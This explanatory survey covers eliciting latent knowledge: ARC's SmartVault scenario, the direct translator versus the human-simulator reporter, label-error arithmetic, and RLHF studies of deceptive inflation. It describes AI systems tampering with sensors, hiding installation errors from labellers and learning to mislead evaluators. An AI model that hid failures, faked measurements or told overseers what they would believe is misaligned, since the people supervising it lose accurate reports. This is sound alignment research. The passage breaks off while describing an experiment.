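# Eliciting what a model knows when its human labellers can be deceived

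## What does it mean for a model to know something its supervisors cannot see?

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety of how to train a machine-learning model to honestly report information that it has and its supervisors lack. Latent knowledge here means information that a model uses in its computation but does not necessarily state in its output. The name comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center (ARC) technical report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu.

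Training adjusts a model's internal settings until its outputs score well against a set of answers treated as correct. For many tasks, those answers come from labellers, people whose judgments are used as the correct answers in training or testing. Labellers can only judge what they can see and understand, so a model that sees more, or understands more of what it sees, may learn facts that no labeller thought to ask for.

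### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together in ways too intricate for a person to operate, so the owners watch the room through a camera and leave the controls to an AI system. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. A search procedure runs many action sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose forecast looks best. Human labellers judge how good forecast videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgements.

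Some plans are simple enough for anyone to follow. Others are long strings of commands that nobody can interpret, although labellers can still check whether the final picture shows a diamond. Some of these leave a diamond on the screen while a thief takes the real one. The plan might put a convincing fake on the pedestal or interfere with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog retelling of the story, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. Making cameras or other measurements show a good outcome that did not happen is called sensor tampering. The system can choose such a plan without any ill will, because the search ranks plans by how their forecasts look, and a photograph of the diamond looks as good as the real one.

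### The case for more cameras

Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, including some that watch the others, and to ask labellers to pay closer attention, but they don't want to rely on these measures. People can only learn by trial whether a given set of sensors holds out against a given system, and Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, including for systems that plan far better than the people who installed the cameras. They also think the arrangement is unstable, since the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. A human inspector who walks into the vault counts as one more sensor, and in the scenario that worries them most, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself.

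Sensors also help only as far as people can interpret their data. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR data (distance measurements by laser) to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the drone but cannot interpret the laser points. The drone's model infers the shape and distance of nearby objects from them, and these facts are latent for the person asking the questions.

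Using several sensors can still help, because a plan that fakes only some of them leaves a contradiction that an overseer can notice without understanding the plan. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the vault as short Python programs in which a list holds a "Diamond" object and three measurements check the object's shine, its hardness, and whether the printed description of the vault contains the word "Diamond". In one of their examples, faking all three requires using a rock as hard as a diamond and overwriting two functions. The researchers trained detectors on contradictions between measurements, and these detectors beat simple baselines on three of their four datasets. No method did so on the fourth, which concerned whether programs were correct. The models were small by current standards, and no system in the experiment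 was trying to evade the detector.

Redundant sensors are probably the first thing to buy for a real vault. But they do not give ARC the guarantee it wants, because a system that can fake two measurements may find a way to fake a third.

### What the predictor must have worked out

ARC prefers to question the predictor. Suppose the photograph goes over the lens at noon and the thief takes the diamond a minute later. A predictor that did not account for the photograph would forecast footage of an empty pedestal. The real footage would show a diamond, so training would push the predictor away from that forecast. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to account for the photograph in some form. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. If the predictor forecasts a diamond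 because of tampering, at least some of the probabilities it assigns to the nodes must reflect the tampering.

Friedl and colleagues support this argument with a theorem by Richens and Everitt, who proved that in almost all environments of a certain restricted kind, an agent that chooses optimally under every change of circumstances must have learned the true causal structure. Real predictors fall short of that standard, so the theorem supports the intuition but doesn't prove it for any actual predictor. A predictor might also find a shortcut that avoids computing the truth. Roger and colleagues hoped that forecasting their measurements would require a model to compute the truth first, but they knew of no simple test to confirm this, and they doubted it for the dataset of programs.

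A commenter under ARC's announcement of the report on the forum LessWrong raised a subtler case, in which the tampering is complete and the camera receives its picture from a box that simulates an undisturbed room. From then on, a predictor could forecast perfectly well by treating the room as undisturbed, and its forecasts would not depend on whether that was true. ARC replied that the knowledge lies in the previous step, where the predictor had to reason about the tampering to forecast the move into that state. The commenter added that a predictor which then forgot the tampering would be less accurate, since it could not foresee events that break the deception, such as the photograph falling off.

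A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers it computes are its activations. ARC proposes adding a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The hope is that the reporter will be a direct translator, which answers with what the predictor's state represents as true, rather than a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after seeing the same footage. Researchers also use a simpler tool, the probe, which is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results, and read the answer from the total.

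### The same gap in program code

The same question arises with language models. Ribeiro, Devanbu and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, discuss a programming task in which the program is given a list of whole numbers and must return the sum of the odd numbers in even positions. Programmers count positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the right answer is 12, the sum of 5 and 7. One candidate program starts at position 1 and moves two places at a time, so it returns 1. The code is short and tidy, and a reviewer who counts from one would approve it. The reviewer's approval corresponds to the camera image, and what the program actually does corresponds to the diamond.

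CodeLlama 7B, a small open model, gave the faulty program a higher probability than a correct one. When asked how confident it was in each, the model did not rate the correct one higher either. The researchers then gave four models pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, recorded the activations at the end of each text, subtracted one set from the other, and found the main direction of the differences. They scored new programs by their position along that direction, and this score identified correct programs better than the models' output probabilities or stated confidence did.

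On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, using this score to choose among several attempts raised the success rate by an average of 21.3% over a single attempt, compared with 17.7% for the best existing ranking method. On a second set, BigCodeBench, the gain was 51.1%, but picking an attempt at random already gave 32.5%, so much of that improvement did not come from the activations. The researchers knew from tests which programs were correct when they looked for the direction, whereas the owners of the SmartVault have no such tests for the plans that matter.

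Sometimes a model reveals what it knows as soon as it is asked. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 AI-written programs that an automated prover had shown to be insecure and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security flaws. The models identified 70 of the 89 as vulnerable, so they had knowledge they had not applied when writing the code, though the figure does not show how often they would also condemn sound code. A model's verdict can even contradict its own comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, at a high effort setting, passed 28 faulty code changes, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. Haiku may have judged the faulty behaviour to be outside the task, but the study did not establish the reason.

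In these cases, a person can recover the information by reading the whole review or asking a second question, and can check the result. ELK concerns the harder case where nobody can check whether the second answer is better than the first.

### When a model counts as knowing better

Christiano and colleagues do not formally define what it means for a predictor to "know" something about a photograph, and they do not expect to have a formal definition until the problem is solved. Instead, they use a list of informal signs. They consider an example that shows all of these signs compelling evidence that the model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they do not claim that knowledge always requires every sign.

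The first conditions concern the question, which must be about something out in the world, such as whether anything covers the lens, and must have one plain reading, both in the case at hand and in the relevant training examples. The model's answer must differ sharply from the better answer. The thing in question must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must know how people use the words well enough to predict what they would say about hypothetical cases. Otherwise, a wrong answer might just be a misunderstanding.

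The remaining signs concern the inside of the model. Some feature of its computation has to track the fact reliably, such as a pattern of activations that appears when a plan covers the lens and not otherwise. This match must also be part of why the model scores well. In the example, the model's forecast that the camera will show a diamond comes true because the photograph is there. If the photograph had fallen off, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal.

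Under this causal condition, a probe on a model's activations could classify plans accurately without establishing that the model knew about tampering in ARC's sense. A large network may well contain patterns that correlate with tampering but play no part in its forecast, and the probe could be picking up one of those.

Friedl and colleagues have since given the idea a formal version. They note that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of knowledge, and they represent a model's beliefs as a causal model of the world, made up of variables, arrows between them, and probabilities. If someone asks about a variable Y, an answer y is honest when, for every other possible value y′,

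P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations),

where P is the probability according to the model's own picture of the world. Honesty in this sense allows for error. A football referee who trusts a reliable linesman, on the one occasion when the linesman is mistaken, makes an honest call and a false one. The definition comes at a price, because it assumes that people and the model divide the world into the same variables. That sets aside ontology mismatch, a difference between the concepts a model reasons with and those people use, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a crucial part of the problem.

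### Only plain questions

ARC limits the room for dispute by requiring a reporter to answer only questions that people already understand, in cases where the right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. Its researchers call this narrow elicitation. The events themselves may be far beyond human understanding. In the discussion on LessWrong, Cotra gave the example of a robber who uses some complicated new technology to steal the diamond and hack the camera. People can understand that the diamond is no longer in the room without understanding how the technology worked.

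A quick swap of the diamond for a fake falls within these limits. Replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years does not, because reasonable people could disagree about whether the old diamond is still there. An AI that describes the world in terms of physical fields may have no single item in its picture that corresponds to a familiar object such as a chair, but it should still say yes when someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. If a person has secretly replaced the chair with a lookalike, the answer "nothing has happened to it" is plainly wrong, whatever one thinks makes a chair the same chair over time. The authors care most about why the chair looks the same.

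This is a modest aim for a method meant to make powerful AI safe, but the authors think there is a good chance it suffices, because people do not have to settle what a good future looks like before they can reach one. They need to stay safe and have room to grow wiser, so they can leave the hard questions to their future selves. Whether people are safe is mostly a straightforward question. Once it becomes unclear whether someone is alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong, so a reporter does not have to handle the unclear cases well. In the authors' sketch, a person uses the reporter's answers to judge roughly the next 24 hours and to choose whom to trust with later decisions. They usually choose a near-future version of themselves, who then does the same.

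They also point out that the plan could miss subtle manipulation. For example, a brilliant marketer might show someone a ten-second advertisement that leads them, five years later, to devote their time to making paperclips. Every plain question about that person's health and safety would still get a reassuring and correct answer. They hope to catch such manipulation by comparing many possible futures that looked equally good beforehand and distrusting the one that differs from the rest, but they say this idea needs much more work.

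Two readers doubted that plain questions always remain unambiguous. Charlie Steiner argued that human judgments depend on the details of how people model the world, and that a search for good-looking plans may turn up exactly the cases where those details matter. Ramana Kumar asked how the presence of the diamond could be unambiguous if no set of observations would reveal it. ARC conceded to Kumar that it had no precise definition of "no ambiguity", but pointed to toy universes in which one can specify exactly which features of the world give rise to beliefs about diamonds, and can say whether those features are present, although nobody inside could find out. That is enough for rejecting a training method, which takes only one clear failure. Steiner's worry becomes pressing when a method has no clear failures left and someone has to decide whether to rely on it.

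## Why is training on correct answers not enough to make a model report what it knows?

The obvious way to get an honest reporter is to train it on questions that people can answer, and Christiano and colleagues use this as their baseline. A weak AI runs the SmartVault using plans simple enough that labellers can follow every step and say confidently whether the diamond is still there. Some of the plans tamper with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone can tell. The reporter learns from the labellers' answers. The developers leave out difficult plans because people would often label them wrongly. They hope that a reporter that answers honestly about simple plans will also answer honestly about plans that nobody can follow.

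Earlier in 2021, Christiano had described a broader version of the plan in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose an AI that manages someone's money infers from executives' behaviour that two companies have been in talks for a month. It expects them to announce a merger, so it buys a stock. It has also learned to answer ordinary questions whose answers people could check. The owner doesn't need it to justify the purchase, but wants it to mention the merger and the talks when asked what is going on at the two companies.

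Training on correct answers doesn't ensure that a model reports what it knows, because another way of answering does equally well in training, even if no labeller ever makes a mistake. It is still reasonable to hope that the model will report what it knows, since putting the predictor's understanding into words may be the easiest way to answer.

### How the predictor and the labeller reason

To show this, Christiano and colleagues have to assume something about how the predictor works inside, and they choose a Bayes net. Besides nodes and arrows, a Bayes net has a table for each node, which gives the probability of each of its values once the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) are known. Multiplying the entries gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

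P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ).

The predictor's net has nodes for the first part of the video, the plan and the second part of the video. Its many other nodes could stand for anything from the voltage on a wire to whether the diamond is in the room. To make a forecast, the predictor fixes the first part of the video and the plan at their known values, computes the probabilities of all the other nodes' values, and reads off those for the second part of the video.

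The labeller reasons with a different net, whose nodes stand for familiar things such as diamonds and robbers. The labeller sees the whole video and the plan, works out what probably happened, and looks up the nodes that the question is about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a labeller puts the chance of a theft at 1% and thinks that one thief in a thousand could leave a perfect picture of the diamond on the camera. If the diamond is safe, the camera is certain to show it. Once the labeller has seen a diamond on the screen, the probability of a theft is

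(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. The labeller has reasoned correctly from what people know. But the plan is a long string of commands, and the labeller cannot see that it puts a photograph over the lens. The predictor's net does represent the photograph.

### What each reporter computes

After the predictor has run, the direct translator computes the value of each node in the human net from the nodes in the predictor's net. The human net might have a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country", while the predictor's net might have a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator searches these points for the diamond and sets the human node to the description that fits. It then answers the question from the human nodes, as a person with those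 beliefs would. If the predictor's net places the diamond in the robber's pack, the translator reports a theft, whatever the screen shows.

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot define these functions in general or explain why they should exist. Their rough idea is that both nets predict well because both correspond to reality in some way, so a translation could go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human net.

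The human simulator takes only three things from the predictor: the first part of the video, the plan, and the forecast of the second part. It enters them in a copy of the human net, repeats the labeller's reasoning, and gives the answer the labeller would give. It doesn't use anything else the predictor has worked out, including that a photograph is covering the lens.

In training, the two reporters give the same answers for different reasons. The human simulator matches the labels because it repeats the process that produced them, while the direct translator matches them because the labellers' beliefs about these simple plans are true. Their answers differ only when a plan would lead a person to a false belief and the predictor's net contains the truth. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the owners gain nothing by asking questions, because when a plan covers the lens and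 produces a good picture, the reporter will also give a reassuring answer.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the training set has 1,000 videos that people can check completely. The diamond is safe in 900 and visibly gone in the other 100, and both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. A stronger system then proposes 100 new plans. In 90, everything is as it appears. The other 10 involve a theft and tampering that nobody could detect from the video or the commands, although the predictor's internal state represents both.

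| Reporter | 1,000 training videos | 90 new plans without hidden tampering | 10 new plans with hidden tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 correct | 90 correct | 10 correct |
| Human simulator | 1,000 correct | 90 correct | 0 correct |

Developers usually check how well a model generalises by testing it on data held back from training. If they held back 200 of these videos, both reporters would get all 200 right, and a million more videos of the same kind would not distinguish them either. Asking the reporter whether it is honest doesn't help, because a model that says whatever its questioner is most likely to believe will also answer yes, as Astral Codex Ten illustrates.

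The human simulator's score of 90 out of 100 makes it look safer than it is. The system searches for a plan that has a good-looking forecast and that the reporter labels safe, and all ten bad plans meet both conditions.

### Why the training score cannot decide

The general argument takes only a few symbols. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the training cases and y₁, …, yₙ their labels, and let ℓ be the loss, a number that measures how far an answer is from its label. The average loss of a reporter f is

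L(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

If another reporter g gives the same answer as f in every training case, every term in the sum is the same, and so L(f) = L(g). This holds for any loss that depends only on the answers. It also holds for someone who weighs the two reporters by Bayes' rule. Both fit the labels equally well, so

P(f | data) / P(g | data) = P(f) / P(g),

and the odds after seeing the data are the same as the odds before.

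The learner's inductive bias determines whether training produces a model that reports what it knows or a human simulator, which gives the answers a human labeller would give. This bias is a built-in tendency to arrive at some solutions sooner than others, and it depends on the network's design, its starting values and the training procedure. Developers can try to shift it by adding a penalty that is larger for the human simulator, but any labelling mistakes that the human simulator can predict make training more likely to produce it.

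Friedl and colleagues have proved a version of this argument for any evaluator, human or not. In one of their examples, an agent is trained on an engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the agent may have learned to predict the engineer's verdict instead of judging whether the code is correct. It would then approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to spot.

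The theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in any training situation but would make some elsewhere. During training, an agent that aims to give the most probable answer behaves exactly like one that aims to give the evaluator's answer, so both get perfect scores. Outside training, the second agent repeats the evaluator's mistakes. A training method that doesn't distinguish between agents with perfect scores may produce the second agent.

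The paper's title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests a stronger result than the theorem proves. The theorem shows that such a method cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it does not show that the method will fail, or how often. It also does not cover methods that favour one of the agents for another reason, such as how it works internally.

Economists have ways to reward people for honesty. A forecaster whose pay follows a proper scoring rule earns the most on average by stating the probabilities they believe. Rewards can work on an AI too, as long as someone can check the answers. Friedl and colleagues suppose that an infallible video review checks every call their football referee makes, and that he is rewarded for each correct one. His best policy is then to say what he believes. But these schemes take a person's aims as given and apply the reward every time,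 and nobody can reward a reporter for correctly answering a question that nobody can check. Training therefore has to use rewards on questions people can check to produce a reporter that stays honest on questions they can't.

### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a situation in which it might fail. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself, or that training would have led to the good reporter after all. If this fails, the builder needs a new method. The breaker defeats the baseline plan this way, using the human simulator as the bad reporter,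 without anyone running an experiment.

The breaker's stories sometimes turn out to be impossible. In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano imagines an AI that predicts its camera footage by simulating the world at the level of atoms. No AI could do this, because the computer running the simulation is part of that world and cannot simulate itself in full detail. Christiano then changes the story so that the AI reasons about some things only roughly, but still in terms unfamiliar to people, and concludes that the failure could probably still happen.

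In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to submit proposals. According to *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This could mean that there are few simple ideas to find, but the entrants had probably all started from the same report, which could also explain the overlap.

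The breaker needs to find only one plausible failure to win, which is what ARC means by working in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues work this way because they fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. They also expect theory to progress faster this way, since it is often easier to think of one way a method could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice.

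The standard excludes some failures that fit the training data. For example, a reporter could answer every question correctly until 2022 and then say "banana", and it would fit any training set collected before that year. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect ordinary techniques for discouraging needlessly odd solutions to prevent them. They don't think those techniques rule out the human simulator, which follows a single rule throughout. Applying the standard still requires judging which failures are plausible, and an optimist may judge differently.

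### The case for expecting honesty anyway

Christiano and colleagues don't think real neural networks, or people, reason with one tidy Bayes net. They expect a real predictor to mix rules of thumb, deduction and methods nobody has thought of. But a predictor that used a Bayes net is logically and physically possible, so a method meant to work for every predictor must work for that one. They would also find it strange if a method worked for messy predictors but failed for a tidy one, and they found similar counterexamples in the other simple cases they tried. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that a bigger, messier model is more likely to have a given desirable property, such as being easy to understand, in some of its parts, but less likely to have it in all of them.

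This is a good argument against the claim that the baseline always works. But it gives little idea of how often the baseline would produce a human simulator in a real network, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to use the baseline.

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reports his impression that a large share of the machine-learning researchers who are optimistic about alignment expect there to be some way to get sufficiently capable models to generalise honestly. On this view, "say what you believe" is a simple rule, and a model that already has the beliefs only needs to express them.

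Christiano replies that "predict what a person would say" is also a natural rule to learn, especially for a model whose main task already involves predicting people. Such a model could reuse that ability, whereas honest reporting might require it to learn a new way to translate its internal concepts into words. The strength of this reply depends on the model. A language model trained on human writing has been trained extensively to predict what people say, but that writing also includes many honest answers.

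Other critics think the worst-case standard is too strict, since any method will surely fail under some conditions. Christiano also calls feasibility one of his biggest concerns. In *My research methodology*, he guessed there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of serious failure, and said his optimism came largely from intuition. He also thought there might be an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted to pursue theory and experiments at the same time.

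### What evidence would help

Good answers to the training questions don't show whether a model is reporting what it knows. To test that, researchers need questions that they can answer themselves but leave out of training. Christiano proposed such an experiment in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It starts with a model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Researchers train the model to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of French words. They then ask about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad, and bilingual people judge the answers. The model has this knowledge because it uses tone to predict the next word. The experiment tests whether it reports that knowledge without any training on questions about tone.

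Questions about tone may be harder than questions about grammar, so Christiano suggests comparing two models on the same category, one trained on it and one not. Models usually generalise better from a large variety of examples, but he prefers three to five categories to a thousand because he expects the real problem to involve only a few big jumps. These go from questions people can answer quickly, to those that take careful thought, to those that need a very thorough analysis, to those that people always get wrong.

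A model could do poorly without having become a human simulator. Christiano expected models like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to fail for more ordinary reasons long before they became human simulators. To tell the difference, researchers would need questions on which people make predictable mistakes. A human simulator would repeat those mistakes, while a confused model would make different ones.

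A good result would also have limits, because a language model's training text probably includes honest explanations of French sentences. The model could have learned to explain them honestly from that text, and no such text exists for facts that no human knows. Christiano therefore thought that games would make a better test. For example, a model could learn StarCraft without reading anything about it, and then learn to answer questions about its matches.

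He put the chance of a strong positive result in the translation experiment at about 50%, while a commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result above 80%. They agreed that a negative result would count against relying on generalisation, but not against using AI to help people check harder questions.

Researchers are still trying to use generalisation. The method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight that ranges from weak to strong, gives it information about the quality of that oversight, and in deployment asks it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might learn to come closer to the truth as the evaluator improves, or it might learn to imitate the best evaluator from training. If that evaluator made no mistakes in training, both behaviours would again have the same loss.

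## What happens when the labellers have been fooled?

Suppose that in five of the 900 training videos where the diamond looks safe, a thief has swapped it for a fake. No labeller notices, so all five are labelled "safe". The human simulator also answers "safe", so it still matches all 1,000 labels. If the predictor's state represents the swaps, the direct translator reports five thefts and matches only 995 labels. The two reporters tied before these errors, but training now favours the human simulator, which misses the thefts.

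Random mistakes, such as when a labeller understands a video but hits the wrong key, do not favour either reporter. Neither can predict these slips, so both lose a point for each one. With 20 such slips among the other videos, the human simulator matches 980 labels and the direct translator 975, so the gap is still five. Random slips do make learning slower and noisier. Systematic errors favour the human simulator because they follow from what the labeller saw and believed, and a model that can predict them can copy them.

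### How many fooled labels training can absorb

Developers can try to offset the human simulator's advantage with a penalty R that is larger for the simulator than for the translator. Let e be the share of labels that are systematically wrong, u the share that are random slips, and λ the weight of the penalty. If training minimises the error rate plus λ times R, the two reporters score

human simulator: u + λR(simulator)

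direct translator: e + u + λR(translator).

The slips cancel, and the direct translator wins only if

e < λ × [R(simulator) − R(translator)].

Christiano and colleagues call the right-hand side the "margin of error". With five wrong labels in 1,000, e is 0.005. Suppose the penalty is 0.8 for the simulator and 0.5 for the translator. At a weight of 0.01, the margin is 0.003, which is less than e, so training favours the simulator. At a weight of 0.02, the margin is 0.006, which is more than e, so training favours the translator.

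Developers cannot raise the weight without limit. A reporter that always says "safe" gets 100 labels wrong, but it is so simple that its penalty might be zero. With these numbers, it beats the direct translator once the weight passes 0.19, so the weight has to lie between about 0.017 and 0.19. That range narrows as labellers are fooled more often, and it disappears when they are fooled in about 38 of 1,000 cases. If the penalty is larger for the translator than for the simulator, the margin is negative, and even perfect labels do not help.

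Collecting more videos of the same quality does not change e, and for some learners it makes matters worse. If a learner weighs the reporters by Bayes' rule, and each reporter gives 99% probability to the answer it favours, then every fooled label multiplies the odds in favour of the simulator by 99. Five fooled labels multiply the odds by about 9.5 billion. Ten times as many videos with the same error rate would contain 50 fooled labels, which would multiply the odds by a number with a hundred digits. The learner's initial preference for the translator does not grow to offset this.

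### Which errors can a model predict?

Whether a labelling error is random depends partly on what the predictor knows. In *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines teaching an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects on the pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. She slips on a banana peel and presses the button when the object is a scarf. This label has nothing to do with strawberries, but an AI that knows what is on the control-room floor will predict the labels better if it takes banana peels into account.

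The label comes at the end of a chain of causes. A farm grows the strawberry, someone puts it on the pedestal, and User2 sees it, decides what it is and presses the button. A concept from late in the chain, such as "whatever makes User2 press the button", accounts for her mistakes as well as everything that happened earlier, so it fits the labels better than "strawberry" does. Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent system, the best classifier of the labels "will always pass through User2". The system can't find out which concept is the right one by experiment either. If it makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool her, she presses the button, and the result supports the wrong concept.

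On this account, e can grow while the labels stay the same, because a stronger model finds the cause of mistakes that a weaker one treats as noise. A training set that was clean enough for one model may therefore not be clean enough for its successor, and the developers could not tell from the labels alone.

Christiano and colleagues consider imperfect data the lesser obstacle. They see many promising ways to remove errors or tolerate them. Even perfect data would not rule out the human simulator, so researchers need a better method anyway, and nobody will know what kind of data it requires until someone finds that method. A method that clearly favoured the direct translator would also tolerate some errors automatically.

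Yudkowsky worries about the left-hand side of the inequality and ARC about the right. ARC's order of work seems sensible, because a method with a negative margin fails however careful the labelling is. But a positive margin may still be too small, depending on how often real labellers are fooled.

### Repairing the labels

An appendix to ARC's report describes ways to deal with wrong labels. The simplest is to stop asking the reporter to reproduce each label exactly, because a human simulator can do that by copying the labellers' arbitrary habits. Instead, the developers generate an alternative answer and penalise the reporter only if a labeller finds the reporter's answer unambiguously worse. This works badly when the answers are probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room and the reporter had given that a 10% chance, a labeller can't say that 10% was unambiguously worse than 90%. Christiano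 and colleagues think they can avoid this by having the reporter describe one specific scenario, drawn from the predictor's picture of events, instead of giving odds.

More forgiving scoring doesn't help with the five fake diamonds, because the labellers are confident that the diamond is safe and will judge a report of theft to be clearly worse. ARC suggests training an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong. Labellers may then often decline to judge, which is fine as long as they remain confident about enough cases and are almost never wrong about those. ARC mentions error rates as low as one in a billion. Finding these possible mistakes should be easy for an AI that can predict both the truth and what people will say. But ARC concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated AI may be able to make a person doubt anything. It hopes to prevent this by using helpers that are already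 aligned, but doesn't work out the details.

Reducing the number of labels needed would also help. If 10,000 are enough to train an honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 will usually leave no errors in the set. However, some ways of learning from fewer labels, such as letting the reporter share parts of its network with the predictor, could favour the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also expect the honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where it is complex compared with the predictor.

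Their last suggestion is to be extremely careful only where it matters. Developers would take situations outside the training set in which the two reporters disagree. They would then use influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's answers, to find the labels that push training towards the simulator, and recheck or discard them. This could work for five fake diamonds, but it would work less well if hundreds of labellers had been fooled by the same trick, because removing any one of their labels would change very little. Rechecking also helps only if the labeller gets better evidence than the first time.

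### When people see only part of what happens

Companies train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human labellers compare or rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this procedure teaches a model when the labellers see only part of what it does.

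Let s be everything that happens and G(s) its real value to the labeller. The labeller sees only a record o(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about what might have produced it. To the labeller, the apparent value of s is the average over these possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′.

When labellers compare two records, they choose the one with the higher apparent value, and they do so more reliably when the difference is larger. If a given course of events always produces the same record, unlimited comparisons determine G_obs up to a constant, but not G. Training therefore finds the policy (the rule the system uses to choose its actions) that looks best on average.

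Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, both relative to a policy that really is best. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes labellers overestimate the results by more, on average, and also looks better to them. It shows overjustification if it makes them underestimate the results by less, on average, but is really worse. A doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next, is overjustifying. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with any truly best policy that doesn't also look best.

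In one example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. It can stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point. It can also go on to install CUDA, which is worth 11 points in total if it works and −4 if it fails and the log contains the error. Or it can try to install CUDA with a command that discards error messages, in which case a failure is worth −5 because the labeller dislikes hidden errors.

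A log that mentions only the driver has two possible explanations. Either the assistant stopped there, or it hid a failure. If the labeller considers both equally likely, this log is worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2 to them. So a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, although it is really worse. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the averages are:

| Policy | Real value | Apparent value |
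|---|---|---|
| Install the driver and stop | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is a case of deceptive inflation. If the labeller believes with probability p that a silent log conceals a failure, they value the log at 1 − 6p. RLHF favours hiding errors as long as this value is above −4, so the labeller must be more than 83% sure that a failure was hidden before RLHF favours honest logging.

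Greater suspicion can cause the opposite fault. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after installing the driver, but the labeller is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. To the labeller, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while trying CUDA and logging any error appears to be worth −2.5, which is its true value. RLHF therefore selects an installation that will probably fail, because a logged error shows the labeller that the assistant isn't hiding the failure.

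A labeller who knew exactly which policy the assistant was following, and reasoned perfectly, would never misjudge that policy's average value. If the assistant always hid errors, for example, the labeller would read an empty log as a failure. The problem arises when training changes the assistant's behaviour and labellers don't update their beliefs about it to match.

Lang and colleagues tried correcting for what labellers can't see in four small simulations. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the labeller's beliefs found it in three, although they put one of these successes down to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not error messages were switched off, so the labeller's comparisons cannot show whether they value the two differently. Outside a simulation, developers would also have to find out what each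 labeller believes. Lang and colleagues note that it would help if labellers could ask the system about the things they didn't see, but this brings back the problem of getting it to answer honestly.

### Experiments on misled labellers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with real people, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, which was small even then. One answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site and one on judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests,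 because a pilot study had found that people wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

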